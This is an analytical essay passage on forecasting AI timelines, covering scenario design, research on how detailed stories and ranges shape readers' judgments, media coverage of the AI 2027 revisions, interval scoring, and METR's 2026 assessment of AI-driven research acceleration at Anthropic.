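When one team writes both a fast and a slow scenario, it can use the same milestones, dates and definitions in each. It can then change one assumption at a time, as in the two slow scenarios of the British set. Readers who compare *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology* have to line up the milestones, dates and definitions themselves, and the two differ on speed, adoption, politics and the nature of intelligence all at once.

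The main weakness of using a single team is that it may do a worse job of writing the scenario it thinks less likely. Shell's planners wrote some of their alternative scenarios to persuade managers that they were implausible. The planners were right about oil, but a team that was wrong could have used the same technique just as effectively. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which its authors thought less likely, had a milder form of this problem.

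Outside reviewers help, as when they persuaded CFG that an arms race need not end in war, but the choice of reviewers matters. CFG's published list includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson of Forethought, and Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's scenarios. It does not include Narayanan or Kapoor. Because some of the same people contributed to several of these sets, a fast takeoff that appears in more than one of them is not separate evidence each time.

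Rival teams are more likely to notice each other's mistakes and to make the best case for the future they expect. They could still produce comparable scenarios if they first agreed on what to describe, such as the share of AI research that AI does, the unemployment rate and the top company's lead in 2028, 2030 and 2035. Each team would write the story it believes, and a separate panel would estimate which story is closest to what will happen. Some of the questions would be awkward, since Narayanan and Kapoor would need to put dates on a gradual process and *AI 2027* would need to describe the economy in years its story never reaches.

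## What readers infer from a range and from a story

Readers can come away from a scenario with a forecast its writers never made, even if the writers chose the date carefully and explained it in a footnote. Psychologists have long studied how people judge the likelihood of detailed stories, and more recently how they read ranges and charts. Hardly any of their experiments concern AI, so applying the results to AI timelines involves some guesswork.

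### Why detail persuades

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events includes the suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

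People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman found this among 245 students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Each person in these experiments saw only one version of the question. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this rules out the explanation that people took the short version to mean a break without an invasion. But some forecasters may not have thought of Poland until the question mentioned it, and the reminder would have given them a good reason to think a break more likely. Similarly, someone who learns from *AI 2027* how AI could automate its own research may reasonably raise their estimate of that happening in 2027. They would still be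 wrong to think the whole story more likely than the automation alone.

Many people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even when they see both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% chose the second option. When the second option was instead that he had had a heart attack and a different man in the survey was over 55, only 29% of a similar group made the error. The causal link between age and heart attack accounted for much of the error. Scenario writers try to give every event a cause, so their readers may make the same error.

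An added cause also seems to have more effect when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Adding an invasion of Poland more than tripled the forecasters' estimates. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices raised their estimates of a 30% fall in American oil consumption by much less, from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If they were right, *AI 2027* should have had its largest effect on people who had never heard of recursive self-improvement.

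Counting cases helps people avoid the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men surveyed fell into each group, 65% of students gave the higher figure to men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. When they asked how many men out of 100, the share fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes a later dispute in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such wording makes the fallacy disappear, though in these experiments it only became much rarer.

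Scenario writers could borrow this method by asking readers to picture 100 possible futures. Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so about 20 of his 100 futures would have AGI by then. Probably none would match the story in every detail.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem likelier, even without explaining why it would happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the result, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems likelier once it is easier to picture. Later researchers found that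 imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect.

*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect on mock jurors, who read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence. They gave more weight to his claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match too.

In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. A story about AI might likewise change whether readers expect something dramatic without changing the year they predict.

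Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that one reason for writing a scenario was that it feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. That is a fair aim if people had been giving short timelines too little weight. But a scenario can make an unlikely future feel just as real, so how realistic a story seems is weak evidence that it will happen.

### Whether several scenarios help

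If one detailed future seems too likely, a second that contradicts it might restore some doubt. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, because detail makes extreme futures believable and people otherwise tend to give ranges that are too narrow. His MBA students forecast subjects they chose themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and widened their ranges after using scenarios. He had no control group, so some of the widening could have come from thinking about the question for longer.

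Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. Those who had read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who had read one.

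The two results are compatible because Schoemaker measured the width of a range, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main finding is about how sure people were that their forecasts were right. Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately and found that it did depend on the number and type of scenarios people had read. Earlier experiments had found that extra information could make people more confident in a prediction while making them less certain which values were possible. Somebody who reads a fast and a slow AI scenario could therefore widen their range from 2028–2035 to 2027–2045 and feel surer of the new range than of the old one.

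The studies also differ in who wrote the scenarios. Where confidence fell, people usually had to think up their own scenarios, while where it rose, researchers gave them finished ones. People may find their own scenarios more plausible or more relevant. Readers of *AI 2027* are given a finished scenario. Players in the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises are more like the people who thought up their own, since they invent many of the events themselves.

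The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). In its workshops, transport executives and planners judged real proposals for American roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert spent a morning on one scenario, then heard in the afternoon how other groups had judged the same projects in different scenarios.

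In one workshop, experts changed nearly 70% of their judgements about projects during the exercise. Their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale that ends at 1, because some became surer and others less sure. Opinions tended to shift towards the single scenario each expert had been assigned. When a project was useful in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, and when it was wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average.

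The experts were randomly assigned their scenarios, so these changes of mind had little to do with which future was more likely. A minister who reads only *AI 2027* could be swayed in the same way as an expert who saw only the morning's scenario.

In a third workshop, people favoured more flexible investments after seeing several scenarios. Recommendations to commit money to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% of the total. This workshop also had no control group, but it suggests that a set of scenarios can improve a plan without making people less confident, which is closer to what Shell's planners wanted from their scenarios.

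### When the second scenario backfires

Giving people both a best-case and a worst-case scenario can also make their forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, asked 68 business students to forecast demand for phones and tablets from charts of past sales. The charts showed random variation around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the charts missed it by 17 units on average, while those who also received the two scenarios missed it by 23 or 24.

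The students seem to have believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. The scenarios also did not make them less overconfident. Goodwin and colleagues calculated how much variation in demand each student's answers implied. It was too little in 402 of 408 cases, with no significant difference between the groups.

Something similar could happen with a fast and a slow AI scenario. Readers might remember the fast scenario after an impressive new model and the slow scenario after a disappointing model, and then overreact to each release. The comparison is imperfect because AI capabilities have a real upward trend and the sales figures had none. A new AI result therefore contains some information about where the trend is going.

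*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) found a different problem in two experiments on product demand and a stock market index. People forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. Logically, the opposite scenario should have made no difference, since it described a different world. If AI scenarios have the same effect, publishing a slow scenario beside a fast one could lead readers to expect even faster progress in the fast one.

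Sets of AI scenarios that omit probabilities usually present each story as plausible rather than probable, but readers may not draw the careful distinction that planners do. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people in a simulated planning exercise for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". They gave much the same values for "probable" and "plausible", and different ones only for "surprising".

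A team that wants readers to be less certain therefore can't rely on adding a second story. The evidence is somewhat better for telling readers the range, and for asking them to think of their own route to a late date before showing them a fast scenario.

### Showing the range itself

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people trusted numbers and their source only slightly less when told the numbers were uncertain, although forecasters sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will lose people's trust. Their five experiments, published in 2020, involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed when a statement was included, and their trust fell mostly when it expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

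This is encouraging for anyone who publishes a timeline, but those experiments concerned facts about the present. Nobody knows exactly how many people migrated last year, but readers can assume that the true figure is near the estimate. Some AI timelines have ranges of more than fifty years, which could reduce readers' trust in a forecaster more.

A range of 2027 to 2085 is more likely to contain the right date than one of 2030 to 2035, but it may make the forecaster sound less knowledgeable. People expect experts to be precise and speakers to be informative. In an experiment on climate predictions, participants chose the narrower range more often when asked which prediction was most likely to be correct than when asked which conveyed the most uncertainty. A forecaster who widens a range to reflect real uncertainty may therefore be less persuasive than an overconfident rival.

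The psychologists Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn found in 2013 that some people who saw a range of possible temperatures on a weather graph read its ends as the day's high and low. A reader could similarly take an AI timeline of 2027 to 2085 as the period over which AGI will gradually arrive, instead of a range of possible dates for a single event.

Showing separate outcomes can make a distribution easier to read. In 2015 Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared error bars and violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, with an animation that showed randomly drawn outcomes one at a time. People who watched the animation were much more accurate at comparing two or three uncertain quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, all three displays worked about equally well.

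An AI timeline usually concerns a single quantity, the date of a milestone, so forecasts of when a bus will arrive are a closer comparison. Matthew Kay and colleagues tested ways of displaying these forecasts in 2016. They replaced the usual smooth curve with a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability, so that people could estimate their chances by counting. Estimates from people who saw the dots varied slightly less from person to person than estimates from people who saw the curve.

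Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder could be drawn as ten dots, each representing a 10% chance. One dot would fall before mid-2027, four between then and mid-2032, and four between mid-2032 and 2085, while the last would represent a later date or never. The chart would make the early risk and the long tail equally visible. A median does not do this, and neither does a single scenario, which is like one dot described in several thousand words.

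Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing what people conclude from the same AI forecast presented as a median, a range and a story. It would be cheap to run. One group could read *AI 2027*, another could see its authors' ranges, and a third could see both. All three would estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and by 2035. Asking about both dates matters because the story might raise the first estimate without changing the second.

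### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

Without such an experiment, the most direct evidence is the public reaction to *AI 2027*. This evidence has no comparison group and comes mainly from journalists, officials and critics rather than ordinary readers.

In May 2025, within weeks of the scenario's publication, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview while discussing the AI race with China, according to the Irish Examiner. Its critics also took the year seriously. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that the future was far more likely to turn out differently. The same is true of any detailed story, even one that gets the date right, so his argument is weak evidence about the chance of AGI in 2027.

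In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his timeline was now around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. That month, more than seven months after the scenario went online, the team also added a paragraph to the foreword to prevent readers from thinking the team had been confident about 2027.

Marcus wrote that the scenario had "officially been postponed" by its co-creator, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. He also said that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". But Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 still gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during that term, by Toby Ord's calculation. Marcus was more accurate when he wrote that Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade, though with a median in December 2030 the odds were close to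 even.

Marcus also claimed that the United States had built its whole national AI policy around imminent AGI. He argued that *AI 2027* contributed because its talking points resembled the US government's, but this evidence is weak, since American officials were worried about Chinese AI before the scenario existed. An official's feeling cheated when a forecast moved by a couple of years is more telling, because it suggests that he had taken 2027 as a promise.

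### The delay that the newspapers reported

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025. The *Irish Examiner* soon reported, under almost the same headline as one in the *Guardian*, that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034.

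The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January with a list of mistakes in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new date from the model's median inputs. They also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was using the inputs of Lifland, who had always expected AGI later.

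The size of the delay depends heavily on which dates one compares. A year listed in the table without a month means the middle of that year, which is Lifland's convention.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story, then in the model with Lifland's inputs | December 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
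| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |

The first row reflects a change of opinion, but it also compares different people and different statistics. Only the other three rows show how much a person's opinion changed.

The words "postponed" and "delays" add to the confusion because they make a forecast sound like a schedule, which slips when somebody falls behind and rarely moves earlier again. A forecast can move in either direction. The AI Futures Project made this point in April 2026, when it moved its dates earlier under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

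### Readers' errors and the authors' part in them

Readers were clearly at fault for some of these mistakes. The dates on the model's website were labeled as coming from Lifland's inputs, so a reporter who attributed them to Kokotajlo hadn't read carefully. Readers who treated a later median as proof that AGI could not come early were also wrong.

The mix-up between the most likely year and the median is harder to blame on journalists. The Irish Examiner reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It then compared that guess with a different kind of date, because the comparable one was hard to find. The AI Futures Project calls the comparison wrong "but tricky" and says other people have also struggled to follow its changes. Careful and careless readers have both made this mistake, so the presentation probably deserves much of the blame.

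The authors and their readers share responsibility for the belief that the authors were sure of 2027. The authors had stated their uncertainty several times, and a critic or a White House adviser could be expected to read that far. But Max Harms was right that the main caveat was too easy to miss in a footnote, and the month-by-month dates make the year look precisely calculated. If Tversky and Kahneman's results apply here, the detailed causal story would also have made the year more convincing.

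The team has since changed the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs, because people assumed the dates were his anyway. It also published both kinds of date side by side, but could not easily change the title.

The title also drew attention away from other parts of the forecast. The AI Futures Project considers the speed of takeoff at least as important as when it starts, but its clarification is almost entirely about dates because the articles focused on them. A reader who learned only that the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2030 would have missed the more alarming claim that AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

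Lifland said on AXRP that the scenario's reception was mostly good, though he had not expected people to fixate on the year. The scenario got far more attention than he had expected, at roughly the 90th percentile of his predictions. He also thought that people who came to AI safety through the story probably understood the danger better than they otherwise would have.

But he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario. The team had hoped that readers who disagreed would write their own versions. A few did, but their versions were less exciting to him than he had hoped. The experiments on self-written scenarios suggest that the few who wrote one might have learned more about their own uncertainty than anyone who only read the original.

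## How ranges and scenarios are checked and revised

A forecaster can make a range more likely to contain the right date by widening it, so a fair score has to count width as well as error. The interval score, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. If the event falls outside an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the event and the nearer end of the range.

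Suppose one forecaster gives 2027 to 2040 as an 80% range for some milestone, and another gives 2027 to 2032.

| 80% range | Score if the event comes in 2028 | Score if it comes in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040 | 13 | 13 |
| 2027–2032 | 5 | 45 |

The factor of ten gives forecasters a reason to report their honest range. Extending the late end by a year always adds one point to the penalty, but avoids up to ten if the event comes later still. This improves the average score only while the chance of such a late event is above 10%, so a forecaster does best on average by ending the range at their real 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the early end at the 10th percentile. For a 50% range, which leaves out 25% at each end, the factor is four.

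A single score is still a poor test of a forecaster's skill. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so it will score at least 58 however well he judged the odds. A careless guess of 2027 to 2032 would score better if the coder arrived any time up to the spring of 2037. Only a long record of forecasts can separate skill from luck, because about eight in ten of a good forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the answer.

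Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, since it hasn't happened yet. The first scores will also favour forecasters who expect it soon. If AGI arrives in 2028, every forecast can be scored then, but a forecaster who expects it in 2080 can't be proved right for half a century. In the meantime, forecasters grade predictions about what should happen before AGI arrives.

### Grading the story so far

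In a February 2026 post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. If that ratio had held, the scenario's date for the superhuman coder would have moved from March 2027 to about March 2028, and its date for superintelligence from December 2027 to about May 2029.

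The overall figure combines measures that differ widely. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, it mostly reflects benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The leading companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the companies' own work, had reached only 17%. Uplift is the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, the story's central mechanism, so a grader who cared mainly about that could have given the scenario a much worse mark. One of the graders later replied that revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

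An earlier check by an outsider was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the autumn of 2025, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had more or less happened by the end of September, and called this about one month behind. But five months of predicted events had taken six months, which is a pace of about 83%. The post also noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

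Forecasters who expected slower progress have done worse on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters predicted test scores for June 2025. The experts gave AI a 21% chance of scoring as high as it did on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the superforecasters gave it 9%. AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a chance of about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%.

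The tournament's participants and the panel that the institute surveyed on AGI in 2026 were different groups, though both included superforecasters. The result weakens the argument that forecasters with good records elsewhere are a safe default on AI. It doesn't show that either group's AGI dates are too late, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will master tests and still be right that tests are a poor guide to the rest of human work.

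### Four revisions in nineteen months

Lifland and Kokotajlo published new forecasts four times between the release of *AI 2027* in April 2025 and November 2026. They didn't always emphasize the same milestone, so the table compares medians only between updates with the same milestone.

| Period | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI (AGI) | From 2028 to December 2030 | From 2031 to January 2035 |
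| December 2025 to April 2026 | AC | From late 2029 to mid-2028 | From mid-2032 to mid-2030 |
| August to November 2026 | SAR | From about the end of 2028 to 2027 | From about 2030 to 2027 |

The forecasters first moved their dates later, mostly because they rebuilt the model, and then earlier, largely because new AI systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them. In August their dates hardly changed, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that they had become somewhat more confident because they had better methods and evidence. Less than three months later, Lifland brought forward his median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about three years.

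### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main cause of the November revision. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount records, algorithmic efficiency data, staff surveys, and its spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 employees, but some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic turned down a few data requests.

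METR's central number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is rightly wider than the trend's confidence interval, which allows for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

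Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Any company that has been catching up with its rivals will seem to accelerate when compared with its own past.

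Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, also affect the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. He had always doubted that reading and thinks the internal models rule it out, but outsiders can't test those models.

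### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so it looked for other explanations for the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's headline estimate is a speedup of 1.9, and taking 80% of the increase above 1 gives a speedup from AI alone of about 1.7. The same calculation for its low and high estimates, 1.3 and 3, gives about 1.2 and 2.6.

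The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a partly different explanation. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, their analysis suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration, and leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But if Imas and Garicano are right, the 80% share is probably too high.

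Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff also told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

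METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress within the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in this conclusion.

### What the public could not see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public version. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them.

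Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That would be harmful if the speedup is dangerous. The argument is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets to protect, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

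Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the report, so its possible biases matter. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. However, its researchers had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. They also disagreed about the evidence, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

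According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, told readers that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence. But from reading the report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and concerns older models. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

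### From a speedup to a date

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates implied a speedup from AI of about 1.7x, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In February, the same forecasters had found that real progress was slower than in the scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive of the group's.

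They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
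| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use figures from one company, Anthropic, and several depend on the same METR report, so they would all be wrong if Anthropic's recent gains turned out to be a temporary spurt. The straight-line methods are also conservative in that they leave out any further speedup from automation.

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most care. The forecasters left their model unchanged, discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, and looked at when SAR arrived in the remaining runs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, those runs come from a part of the model to which he had given less than 4% probability. Discarding the others is correct if METR's estimate is right, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were much lower.

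Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress this much, and thinks METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if AI had and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The report should then raise the forecaster's estimate from 4% to 20%. To reach 50%, the forecaster would have to think the report was 24 times as likely if AI had sped up progress this much as if it hadn't.

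The forecasters based their view on other evidence as well as the model's 4%. They also found that the date moved later when they kept only runs in which the speedup had been about 1.2 in May, because the typical run that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than these. They all judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

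The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not yet explain why their earlier model had given such a low probability to what happened. Filtering the model's runs could repair the forecast if the model failed because one input was wrong, but if the equations are wrong, the runs they kept may be no more reliable than the ones they discarded.

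### Reactions to the new dates

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but perhaps too far. On thezvi, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. METR's report changed his view only a little because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. He thinks people who changed their minds a lot in November should have done so months earlier.

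He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date, so he wants plans that work whether or not the decisive events come in 2027.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further than the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. It will be clear by May 2027 whether either happened, but nobody will be able to score the forecast, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and both would be compatible with neither event happening.

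### Sixteen minutes of real work

In a November post, Ramez Naam challenges the use of benchmark gains to forecast dates. He had already used OpenAI's records of its own research tasks to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Google had since published similar data, and OpenAI had extended its series to October. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, but still found that AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

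Extrapolating METR's time horizons from capability scores gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high.

Naam accepts that part of this gap can be explained by how METR measures tasks. METR uses the time a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may finish up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap with OpenAI shrinks to about threefold.

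A constant gap would not delay automation for long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling, and a factor of three is a delay of less than seven months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolated benchmarks had implied. If that continues, the dates in the November update are too early by years rather than months. But the data cover a few months at one company, where researchers may give harder tasks to better models, so they can't establish a long-term trend.

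METR's report and Naam's data are compatible. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that can work alone for only 16 minutes may still save an expert a lot of time. SAR, however, must work without human help. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence against the speedup that METR measured, but stronger evidence against assuming that a company with such a speedup will soon be able to automate its research completely. A comparable series from Anthropic would help settle this, and Naam criticizes the company for not publishing one.

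### How far a coherent forecast can swing

A forecaster who learns from evidence has to change their mind sometimes, so these revisions don't by themselves show that the earlier ranges were worthless. Probability theory does limit how often a forecaster should revise.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, then sees evidence that raises the forecast to 50%. If their forecasts are coherent, the event happens in half the cases where the forecast reaches 50%. The event's total probability was 20%, so the chance of ever reaching 50% is at most 20% divided by 50%, or 40%. A rise from 20% to 50% is therefore not unusual, and doesn't show that the 20% was a mistake.

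The same rule limits how likely a forecast is to fall. A drop from 50% to 20% raises the forecast chance that the event won't happen from 50% to 80%, so the probability of ever seeing such a drop is at most 50% divided by 80%, or 62.5%. The probability of a round trip from 50% to 20% and back is at most 25%. Two round trips have at most about a 6% chance, and three less than 2%. A forecaster whose estimates keep swinging like this is probably overreacting to news.

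Kokotajlo may have lowered and then raised his forecast in this way once. In January 2024 his median for AGI was 2027, so he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By early 2026 he had cut that to about 20%. In November he and his colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI, which the project treats as AGI, by the same date. If his own figure was around 50%, there was at most a one-in-four chance of his forecasts moving this way. That is no reason to dismiss him, but a second such reversal would be much harder to excuse.

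Even this comparison requires care, because the November figure is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, while the earlier ones may have allowed for delays. If a slowdown had a 20% chance and would certainly push TED-AI past 2027, a conditional forecast of 50% would correspond to an unconditional forecast of 40%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 40%. Comparing his 2030 median for TED-AI with the new 2027 date for SAR would be a worse mistake, because SAR is an earlier milestone.

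The limit also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as TED-AI by the end of 2027. A median date can coherently keep moving later as early dates pass without the event, which accounts for much of the shift in Metaculus's median for weakly general AI. AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence has instead moved earlier in each of the last three AI Impacts surveys, from 2061 to 2042, although the passing of time alone should have pushed it later. Different people answered each survey, but such a steady drift suggests that researchers as a group have been slow to take account of progress, which is a different fault from repeatedly moving forecasts back and forth.

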